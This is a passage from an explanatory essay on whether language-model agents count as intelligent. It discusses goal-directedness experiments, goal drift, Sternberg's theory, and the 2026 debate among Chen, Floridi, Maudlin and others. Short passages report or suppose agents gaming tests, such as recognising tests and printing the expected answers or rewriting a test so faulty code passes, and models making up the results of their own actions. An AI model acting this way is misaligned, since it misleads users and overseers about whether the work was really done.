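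Everitt and colleagues first tested how well the models could estimate the height of a block as a task on its own. Then they made measuring one step in a larger task. Every model took significantly fewer measurements in the larger task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway.

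Another task was to arrange the blocks into two towers of similar height. In one version, a fifth of the model's actions went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared in the feedback. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on goal-directedness, although neither did the task perfectly. They carried out their plans about as well there as when building was their only task.

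Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence. A model had to build a tower from 15 blocks, but the tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that were more goal-directed in the main tasks also tended to build higher towers, though the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. Even with encouragement, models fell well short of what they could have done.

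The models ranked in a similar order across very different tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness was a fairly stable property of these models. But Everitt and colleagues tested only eight models, in March and April 2025, and all the tasks took place in the same block world. They excluded models that reason at length, which often made up the results of their own actions. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how goal-directed the agents of late 2026 are.

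Even a perfect score on this measure would be poor evidence of intelligence, because the measure deliberately removes differences in ability, which are a large part of what people mean by the word. A thermostat should score 1, above nearly all the models, because it makes full use of its one relevant ability, switching the heating on and off. A clever student who makes little effort on an exercise would score badly. The measure does help to test the "goal-directed" half of the criterion.

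### Agents that lose track of the goal

Over a long job, an agent can also drift from its original goal. An agent that is supposed to fix the payment program might find a comment about slow code and spend the rest of the day making the program faster. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one cause of drift, distraction by things that look like goals. The researchers changed an agent's environment in controlled ways and gave it tasks with several goals. Irrelevant cues that resembled a goal affected its behaviour, but it coped with changes that left the task equally difficult and with tasks in which it had to reach one goal in order to reach another.

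This is evidence that the agent's behaviour is connected to its goal, though imperfectly. People get distracted in much the same way, for example when they go upstairs to fetch something and come back without it. If an agent always followed the latest cue, there would be much less reason to say it was pursuing a goal. The experiment did not test drift over jobs lasting many hours, where the original instruction might be a tiny part of the text in the context window.

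### Whether goal-directedness can be measured

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internal states. They discuss a definition on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for a goal. On this definition, a mouse that keeps heading for a piece of cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random. But if there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese.

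Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the method of Everitt and colleagues may handle such cases, because it accounts for what the system can do. Their more general objection is that behaviour in one setting doesn't show how specific a goal is. For example, a mouse in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in that maze fits all three.

Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder. If the first mouse turns away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To decide what to do, the second mouse has to reason about what the first is thinking, including what the first thinks about the second. The calculations quickly become too large to carry out. Agents that work with people or other agents face the same problem.

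Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 very simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They suggest that different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal states, so a goal may have no distinctive internal trace. They add that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese.

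The experiment is weak evidence about language models because it used toy networks and looked only at their weights. Researchers can instead look at *activations*, the values a network computes while it works on a task, which change with the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for information about the goal in activations before and after the agent reasons.

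The objection about specificity is stronger, and it matters in practice. The payment agent's goal might be to process payments correctly or just to make the tests pass. It could achieve the second without the first by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Lassiter and Bent cite research in which agents often used shortcuts to raise their scores on benchmarks. An agent that does this is pursuing a goal its user did not intend.

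Observers can often settle such questions by changing the situation. If the agent's program works on payments that were not in the tests, the narrower description of its goal becomes less plausible. Some uncertainty will remain, as it does with people. A man who goes to the same café every morning may want coffee, company or an excuse to leave the house, and nobody concludes that he has no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard show that a goal may have no single correct description, but not that all descriptions are equally good.

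Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, distinguishes two levels of goal-directedness. At the minimal level, a system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs it. At the higher level, it represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and chooses its actions on that basis rather than merely repeating what has worked before.

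Psychologists can tell these levels apart by changing the value of an outcome. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the food is then made unappealing. A rat that presses to get the food will stop, while one that presses out of habit will continue for a while. A user could test an agent similarly by mentioning halfway through the payment task that all payments will now be in dollars. If the agent drops its plan for converting currencies but keeps the part about time zones, its behaviour depends on the purpose of each step. A written plan is weaker evidence, because a model may write a sensible plan and then not follow it, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with its measurements.

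### Whose goals they are

Someone might still object that the goals belong to the agent's users. An agent works on payments because someone told it to, not because it cares whether they arrive. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent's objectives as a computational analogue of motivation that involves no psychological needs, and people outside the system usually specify what it should optimise.

The usual reply, as with simpler machines, is that employees also use their intelligence on other people's goals. A critic can answer that an accountant, unlike an agent, took her job for her own reasons, such as paying the rent, and could resign. This difference is real, but it doesn't seem to affect her intelligence. If a government forced a mathematician to break codes in prison, she would not have chosen the goal or been free to leave, but breaking the codes would still take intelligence.

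The critic can add that the prisoner still has other goals, even if she can't pursue them. It is harder to say whether something with no goals of its own could be intelligent, and comparisons with people can't settle this because all people have goals of their own. Still, the criterion requires only behaviour directed at a goal, so requiring the goal to originate in the agent adds a condition.

Dung's account suggests a better place for that condition. He treats goal-directedness and autonomy as separate dimensions of agency. A system has minimal autonomy if it can start acting by itself, and high autonomy if it relies on learning and can develop goals its designer did not give it. He wrote that ChatGPT lacked even minimal autonomy because it did nothing until someone prompted it. A developer can now schedule an agent to run every morning, but this adds little, since an alarm clock also starts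 by itself.

Agents set intermediate goals. The payment agent compared the two records without being told to, in order to find out why the test had failed. This shows some autonomy in choosing means. Sternberg's later definition of successful intelligence also includes the ability to formulate one's goals in life, and an agent that stops when its user is satisfied has not shown that ability.

### Whether adaptation that does not last is learning

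The payment agent eventually discovers that it has to convert times before comparing them. If its developer then deletes the context and gives it a similar job the next day, it may start by comparing dates again. The learning reading of the criterion requires that past interactions improve later behaviour. The agent's behaviour improved during the first task, but that improvement may not carry over to the second.

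The agent can apply what it has found out during the task to new cases. If another part of the payment program calculates deadlines, for example, the agent can convert the times there from the start. This is more than holding information, as someone does who remembers a phone number just long enough to dial it. Someone who worked out a rule, applied it correctly to new cases all afternoon and then forgot it overnight would still have learned something that afternoon. By that standard, adaptation within a task is learning, and agents that improve in this way satisfy the learning reading for as long as the task lasts.

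An agent can write a lesson, such as "convert all times first", in a file that it opens at the start of every job, so the lesson survives even though the weights have not changed. Such notes work well for facts and rules, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. A book of advice does not turn a beginner into an experienced programmer, because much of the programmer's skill is noticing what matters without looking it up. An agent whose weights never change can keep collecting advice, but it can't gain that kind of skill from its own work.

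Developers can train a new model on records of the old one's work, and the new model may then have the skill. This counts as the agent learning only if the two models are the same agent. The process resembles teaching, when a teacher uses one pupil's mistakes to improve the lessons for the next.

### Judging agents by Sternberg's three subtheories

Lassiter and Bent list five dimensions of being an agent: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Dung's five are goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, planning, and acting for reasons. Both schemes overlap with Sternberg's triarchic theory of intelligence, which deals more directly with how an agent thinks, how it responds to novelty and practice, and how it relates to its environment. But the two schemes are meant to establish how far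 a system is an agent, not how intelligent it is. Dung does expect planning over long periods to correlate strongly with general intelligence.

#### Planning and monitoring

In the componential subtheory, metacomponents plan, monitor and evaluate the work, and agents do at least some of this. In the block experiments, the models nearly always had the right general approach, and the best were almost perfect at evaluating arrangements and choosing between them. But they needed a hint to reliably consider that their first arrangement might not be the best, which is a failure of monitoring.

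They also measured too little, whereas the older children in Sternberg's research took care over the details of a problem at the start. Later agents succeed at tasks that take people many hours, which suggests that they plan and monitor better, since an agent that never checked its work would seldom finish such a task. They still seem weaker at deciding which problems are worth solving, judging by METR's results on designing evaluations.

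Sternberg's method of measuring components can't be applied directly to language-model agents, because he inferred mental steps from how long people took, and a model's speed depends on its hardware. A researcher could instead count the tokens or tool requests an agent uses on planning and on carrying out the plan. This would show how the agent divides its effort, but not that it has any "mental activity", which Sternberg's definition of intelligence requires.

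#### Novelty and automatisation

There is strong but not conclusive evidence that language-model agents can handle novelty, the first concern of the experiential subtheory. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, and METR kept most of its original software tasks unpublished so that developers could not train models on them. Freelance projects also differ from one another. But an agent's model may have been trained on thousands of similar programs or designs, so a task with new details may still be of a familiar kind.

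Language-model agents mostly lack automatisation, the process by which a person who does the same job every day gets faster and can think about other things while doing it. An agent with fixed weights has to reread its notes every time, and it reasons about the hundredth payment problem with the same network it used for the first.

The agent's nearest equivalent to a practised skill is a program it writes for a step it often repeats. After writing a tool that converts times, it can use the tool with a single request and keep the rest of its context for new problems, which is the benefit Sternberg described. But the skill is in the tool, not in the model, and the tool can't adjust to an unusual case as a practised driver adjusts to ice.

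A model may also have automatised a great deal in training. Its fluent performance would then resemble an expert's, but someone who observed it only after training couldn't see how quickly it had become fluent. Sternberg was interested in people who were still acquiring a skill, and an agent usually reaches its users after that stage.

#### Adapting, shaping and selecting

Under the contextual subtheory, the payment agent adapts when it changes its program after a failed test. Agents can also shape their environment by installing software, reorganising files or writing new tools. But an observer has to look at why they do so, because an agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes has also shaped its environment.

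Selection is harder to find. An agent can choose which website to consult or which programming language to use, but these are choices within a job, and Sternberg had in mind someone who leaves a bad job for a better one. Most agents can't do this because their users decide where they work, so they may lack permission rather than ability. Researchers could test the ability by offering an agent several projects and checking whether it picks those it is likely to do well.

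The requirement that the environment be "relevant to one's life" does not transfer to language-model agents. The Remote Labor Index answers part of Sternberg's complaint about conventional tests by using real projects instead of puzzles, but those projects matter to the lives of the clients and freelancers. If a project fails, the client loses time and money, while the agent goes on to the next instruction or stops.

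Sternberg's definition of intelligence refers to environments "relevant to one's life". As with a chess program, either all of an agent's tasks meet that condition or none do, depending on what counts as a life. Sternberg included the phrase so that psychologists would judge people by the problems they actually face. Used the same way for agents, it is a reason to test them on the work they actually do, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that does that work well is intelligent.

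## The dispute over calling language models intelligent

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues conclude from what language models can do that they already have human-level general intelligence. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, accepts that such models act successfully and even learn to act better, but he denies that they have any intelligence. He therefore rejects outright the claim that goal-directed adaptive behaviour is enough for intelligence.

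### The case for human-level intelligence

The commentary's lead author, Eddy Keming Chen, is a philosopher of science at the University of California San Diego, and not the Chen who compared six definitions of intelligence. The commentary starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Johnson, who described the commentary for the university, explains that this takes both breadth, which is ability in many areas, and depth, which is doing well in them. The areas include mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. A pocket calculator has depth in arithmetic but no breadth.

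Chen and colleagues also list what general intelligence does not require:

- *Perfection*: few experts know everything even about their own subject.
- *Universality*: nobody can do every cognitive task.
- *Similarity to humans*: the human brain is only one way to produce intelligence.
- *Superintelligence*: a system can be generally intelligent without surpassing people.

They didn't think any single test or exact threshold could settle the matter, so they sorted the evidence into three tiers. The first, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They held that the best models had reached the first two tiers and that the third was too much to ask,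 since few people reach it.

The second tier, however, is less demanding than the definition. A model could win olympiad medals without being able to do "almost all" the cognitive tasks that people do. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme but zero for long-term memory storage. Chen and colleagues could reply that Henry Molaison, who had severe amnesia, was still intelligent. That is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about which gaps matter, and their definition doesn't supply one.

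Similarly, they call it an anthropocentric bias to demand that a machine have a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Daniel Story objected, in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, that their definition makes human abilities the standard, and that controlling a body is one of those abilities. They can avoid the objection by not counting movement as a cognitive task, but the conclusion then depends on which tasks they choose to count.

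### What GPT-4.5's Turing test measured

Evidence for the first tier comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Jones and Bergen, two other researchers at the same university. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the commentary.) They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which was the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

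| Program | Share of games in which interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The model was instructed to adopt the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used some slang, mostly answered in fewer than five words, and didn't know much about the world or pretend to. It therefore did best when its replies concealed much of its ability.

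The interrogators rarely looked for that ability. They made small talk in 61% of games, and asked about knowledge, reasoning or current events in only 12%. They were usually right when they judged someone to be human for not knowing a fact that any AI would know. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system seems and does not test intelligence directly.

They also argue, less convincingly, that superficial tricks can't explain the model's success, because it had to seem more human than the real person on the other half of the screen. But some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI, so a superficial feature could win a game. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% means that it fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than the real people did, not that it was more human. The result is good evidence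 of adequate conversation, which is all the first tier requires, but the case for human-level intelligence has to rest on the second tier.

### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

Chen and colleagues point out that we infer other people's understanding from how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. They think we should treat machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, calls this an *inference to the best explanation*, which means comparing the possible explanations of what we have observed and accepting the one that best accounts for it. If the pavement is wet in the morning, for instance, the best explanation is usually that it rained.

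The best explanation can change with what else a person knows. Someone who saw a street-cleaning lorry go past has less reason to think it rained. In Maudlin's own example, a shopper can usually tell at a glance that a grocer's fruit was grown, but not if many people have been making convincing imitations. He argues that the same answer can likewise be good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a machine, because we know that engineers built the machine and that it never grew up or went to school.

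Maudlin is right that such knowledge is relevant. A model's high score is weaker evidence if its developers trained it on similar questions. But other knowledge can strengthen the inference. No machine that could physically exist would be large enough to hold a conversation by looking up every answer, and developers could not have trained GPT-6 Astra on the private ARC-AGI-3 games. A system's origin therefore affects how much evidence is needed, but does not show that no amount would be enough.

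Maudlin thinks that no amount of good output is enough by itself to call a system intelligent, and cites an enormous look-up table like Block's. He adds that, as language models show, an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Such a table refutes a definition of intelligence by output that is meant to cover every conceivable system, but it is a much weaker objection to inferring intelligence from the outputs of actual models.

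### Whether only the human mind is a black box

Vannacci (*AI and the human mind*, *Nature*, 2026) replied that comparing language models with people is unfair because it treats both as black boxes, systems that an observer can judge only by their inputs and outputs. Vannacci argues that only the human mind is a black box. Nobody fully understands how it works, so there is no rival to intelligence as an explanation of human behaviour. Engineers do know that a language model works by statistically optimised prediction of the next token, which explains its behaviour without appeal to intelligence.

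The commentary gives a good answer to this. "Token prediction" describes what engineers trained a model to do and the form of its output, but not how it arrives at a particular answer. A model that prints the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have stored them or worked them out, and it predicts tokens either way. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

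Knowing how the thermostat works counted against calling it intelligent because everything it does can be predicted from one simple rule about two temperatures. But knowing that a language model predicts tokens doesn't let anyone predict what it will say about a difficult legal case.

Even a complete explanation of a system's behaviour would not have to rule out intelligence. If neuroscientists one day explained every step of human thought, they would have explained human intelligence, not disproved it. Vannacci could reply that people count as intelligent whatever their mechanism, since the concept comes from them. But then the machine's known mechanism isn't what disqualifies it. Vannacci accepts that artificial general intelligence is possible, but asks for evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. Under that test, a machine could stop counting as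 intelligent once its engineers worked out how it functioned.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer more specific evidence in another reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a response in *Nature*. They argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour, and describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers.

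The models handled uncertainty worse than the people in the experiment. This is a difference in what the models do as well as in how they do it, and it matters to anyone who relies on their judgement. It doesn't show that the models had no intelligence, because an overconfident person still has some.

### Whether intelligence requires goals of one's own

Critics also object that language models have no agency. Chen and colleagues concede that models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start them. They answer that "intelligence does not require autonomy" and give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They add that autonomy matters to moral responsibility, which is a separate question.

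Will Conner, on Daily Nous, thinks this argument is much too quick. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires the ability to transfer knowledge between fields, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Anyone who holds that view will deny that the Oracle is generally intelligent, so the example can't refute the view.

Chen and colleagues' example of an oracle without independent goals doesn't establish that intelligence is possible without goal-directed behaviour, because a system can be directed at a goal that isn't its own. An oracle that notices and corrects a mistake halfway through a calculation is directed at getting the right answer, although someone else asked the question. The example would have to be an oracle that produces its answers without correcting anything, but such an oracle would be more like a pocket calculator, which Chen and colleagues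 consider unintelligent. In any case, the criterion is that goal-directed adaptive behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, which could be true even if such behaviour isn't necessary.

### Floridi's agency without intelligence

Floridi describes AI as *agere sine intelligere*, Latin for acting without understanding. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Language models process the form of texts, not their meaning.
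2. They nevertheless act successfully, and training with rewards improves how they act.
3. Intelligence requires understanding, which depends on meaning.
4. Language models are therefore successful agents without intelligence.

He has not softened his view since. He holds that AI systems solve problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning", according to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a later lecture.

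Most of the argument depends on what Floridi means by intelligence. In a conversation with two other philosophers (Floridi, Schismenos and Perperidis, 2025), he said he had counted more than twenty senses of the word and that it has no single definition. He denies that machines have semantics, or meaning. He distinguishes simple signals, such as the dance a bee uses to tell others where food is, from the use of language to make sense of the world, which he says only humans do, as far as we know.

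That can't be his standard for intelligence, though, because in 2023 he wrote that parrots have an intelligence any AI would envy, and parrots don't use language to make sense of the world in his strong sense. So he must require something weaker, perhaps the simple kind of meaning he finds in dogs, dolphins and birds. He doesn't say how to test whether a machine has this kind of meaning.

Floridi uses two comparisons to argue that good results reveal nothing about understanding. In the first, a visitor who sees clean dishes can't tell whether Floridi or his dishwasher cleaned them. He concludes that we can't infer the process or its source from the result. But a dishwasher does wash dishes, by a different method. If intelligence is like washing, a machine can have it without working as people do. The comparison supports Floridi only if intelligence is more like washing by hand, which is defined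 partly by its method.

In the second comparison, a person and an AI assemble a million-piece jigsaw of Raphael's *School of Athens* from opposite sides of a transparent screen. The person sees colours and figures, while the AI sees only blank white pieces and fits them together by shape. Anyone watching would think the AI knew that the blue pieces were sky.

Someone who solved the puzzle only by matching blank shapes couldn't say how many people in the finished picture were holding books, but a language model can answer questions about a story it has written, including what would have happened if a letter had arrived a day late. Chen and colleagues think that the ability to answer such questions is all it takes to have a model of the world. Floridi could reply that the model produces these answers by matching forms too. In that case no answer could count as evidence of understanding, and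 his argument would rest on the same assumption as Searle's Chinese Room, that processing symbols by their form can never amount to understanding them.

In 2023 Floridi supported his argument with examples of mistakes made by language models. When he asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, it failed to give the obvious answer, Laura. He also noted that models struggled with simple mathematics and invented references.

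The complaint about mathematics is clearly out of date. The riddle about Laura takes one step of reasoning, and a leading model of late 2026 would be very unlikely to get it wrong. Floridi suspected that the failure would not last, and corrected "is" to "was" in describing ChatGPT's answer. Earlier lists of failures had gone out of date just as quickly. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* recounts how GPT-3 solved most of the easy problems that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had found too hard for GPT-2, and how GPT-4 then solved most of the fifteen he had found too hard for GPT-3. Fabrication has been harder to eliminate, and even the best models still sometimes guess when they lack the facts.

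These changes are a problem for Floridi. If failing a riddle is evidence that a model doesn't understand, solving it must be at least some evidence that it does. He can't accept this while also holding that we can learn nothing about a process from its result. He would be more consistent if he stopped using the models' mistakes as evidence and relied only on the assumption about form and meaning.

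The word "agency" also causes confusion because writers define it differently. Floridi uses it to mean acting successfully and learning to do so better, while Chen and colleagues use it to mean forming one's own goals and acting unprompted. He can therefore say that a model has agency, and they can deny it, without disagreeing about what the model does. Dung avoids this problem by scoring goal-directedness and autonomy separately.

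*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, a reply to Floridi, denies that language models lack intelligence but questions whether they are agents, because it should be possible for things to be "up to" an agent. In the conference report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) attributes such disagreements to a difference between fields, since AI researchers often call a system an agent without assuming that it has subjectivity or moral responsibility.

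### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a human level that machines either reach or miss. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers more kinds of goals and environments. This resembles Legg and Hutter's definition, but they deny that anyone can reduce intelligence to a single score. A researcher would have to divide the world into types of task and decide how much each one matters, and equally reasonable ways of doing this will give the same machine very different scores.

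Legg and Hutter's rankings change with the choice of reference machine, which supports this claim. Some comparisons are still possible without a single scale. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on each of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, so it ranks higher under any weighting that gives some weight to an ability on which their scores differed. When each system is better at something, as with people and language models, the ranking can depend on how the abilities are weighted.

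Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence *familiar* and AI's intelligence *strange*. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours in how it acts or how it works. A dog's is fairly familiar, an octopus's less so, and an AI's least of all. A strange intelligence will probably do some things far better than people and fail at others that people find easy, even within one subject.

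Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore think that odd errors prove little. Researchers have altered photographs in ways that people can't see but that make image-recognition programs mislabel them. Some critics concluded that the programs had never learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite later experiments which found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but it may still recognise most things reliably.

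A similar example came up in February 2026, when philosophers discussed the commentary under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). One reader reported that models asked to draw a possum and label its body parts drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random, so "ear" might point to a foot. He took this to show that the models lacked experience of the world. Another reader suspected an engineering problem, since developers had often trained vision and language models separately and then combined them.

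Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the possum error reveals a weakness in connecting words to places in a picture, but nothing yet about the model's general intelligence. That seems right about a single error. They say only that such errors don't refute general intelligence "on their own", and this qualification is essential because if any failure could be put down to strangeness, nothing would count against a machine's intelligence. Researchers therefore need to find out how far a failure extends. A model that mislabels drawings but can explain where a possum's ears are has a narrower problem than one that gets both wrong.

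They are equally cautious about success, since a machine can do well on IQ tests without the broader abilities those tests may indicate in people. This objection is strong against anyone who relies on an IQ score but weaker against Chen and colleagues, who cite many kinds of performance. Chen's group, too, describes machine intelligence as "alien" and rejects an exact threshold, so the remaining difference is mostly about whether "human-level" means anything definite.

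Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view is the closest in this dispute to the criterion that goal-directed adaptive behaviour is enough for intelligence. On their definition, a thermostat has an extremely narrow intelligence if it has a goal, because it uses information to achieve that goal. They accept that even the simplest system that uses information to achieve goals will succeed in some environments, and that there is no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence. We therefore learn very little from calling a system intelligent unless we specify which goals it can achieve and in which environments.

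### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about AI to two conceptions of intelligence. The people they call *realists* believe that intelligence is one universal process, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. *Pluralists* deny all three claims. Many researchers hold a position in between, often without saying so.

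Realists and pluralists can interpret the same result differently. When a model fails at planning, realists tend to see an engineering problem that more data or a larger network might fix, while pluralists see a mismatch between human thought and statistical pattern matching. Models have improved steadily as developers made them larger, which realists take as progress towards general intelligence. Pluralists reply that developers have only become better at meeting benchmarks that people designed around human abilities.

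The desert ant, for example, keeps track of the direction and distance of its outward journey and uses them to calculate the way home. This works well in a landscape without features, but in a forest an animal does better by using landmarks. Pluralists conclude that no method of navigation is best everywhere. Realists answer that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists deny that it is the same problem, because "path planning" is a description that observers impose on both. More observations of ants won't settle whether the problem is the same.

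Oldenburg and colleagues recommend separating disagreements that more data could resolve from those that depend on such prior commitments. This is good advice, but their contrast between realists and pluralists only partly fits this dispute. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale, as pluralists do, yet apply one definition to every system. Chen and colleagues compare models with people, as realists do, but don't claim that the same process produces intelligence in both. Floridi has a different objection, as he would say that even if there were a universal scale of problem solving, a high place on it would not amount to understanding.

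### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Some of the questions in this dispute call for experiments, and others for a decision about how to use "intelligence".

| Question | Mainly about | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Can models solve problems unlike those in their training data? | Facts | Problems that developers could not have prepared for |
| Do their networks represent what a text is about? | Facts | Changing a network's internal states and observing its answers |
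| Can they pursue one goal for weeks? | Facts | Long projects outside the laboratory |
| Must an intelligent system choose its own goals? | The word | Deciding what the concept is for |
| Does slow learning make a system less intelligent? | The word | Deciding whether intelligence is an ability or the speed of acquiring it |
| Do systems have places on one scale? | Both | Studying how abilities vary together, and choosing how to weight them |

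New evidence has changed some of the factual answers. In a reply from early 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models generalised unreliably to new situations, struggled with long tasks and lacked persistent goals. Since then GPT-6 Astra has learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and the best agents now complete many tasks that take a skilled person a day. The claim about persistent goals has held up better, since most agents still stop when a job is done.

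Even factual questions about language models can depend on how a word is defined. Several readers of Leiter Reports argued that the models can *interpolate*, or fill in between known cases, but can't *extrapolate* beyond them. Someone who knows a child's height at six and at eight interpolates to estimate it at seven, and extrapolates to estimate it at twelve. The difference is clear when only one input, such as age, varies, but a text varies in thousands of ways at once. Another reader pointed out that almost any new input then lies outside the range of the training data in some respect. By that definition, models extrapolate all the time. Critics who mean something stronger, such as inventing a new kind of music, need to say so before anyone can test their claim.

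Both sides accept that language models need far more data than children do, but they disagree about whether slow learning counts against intelligence. Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a year. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so he would call the faster learner more intelligent, even though the two play equally well.

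People who think machines are intelligent often complain that critics keep changing the standard. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that we dismiss a task as merely mechanical once a machine can do it. Changing the standard is sometimes justified, as it was after Deep Blue won at chess, but it is suspicious when the only reason is that a machine has succeeded.

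Supporters can change the standard too. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the commentary for shifting from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term with its own history. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that recent claims weaken the original meaning of AGI, which included reliability in unfamiliar conditions.

The choice of words can have practical consequences. *Scientific American* reports that under a contract revised in October 2025, an independent panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A panel using that definition could accept everything in the *Nature* commentary about what models can do and still reject the declaration because the models were not autonomous enough.
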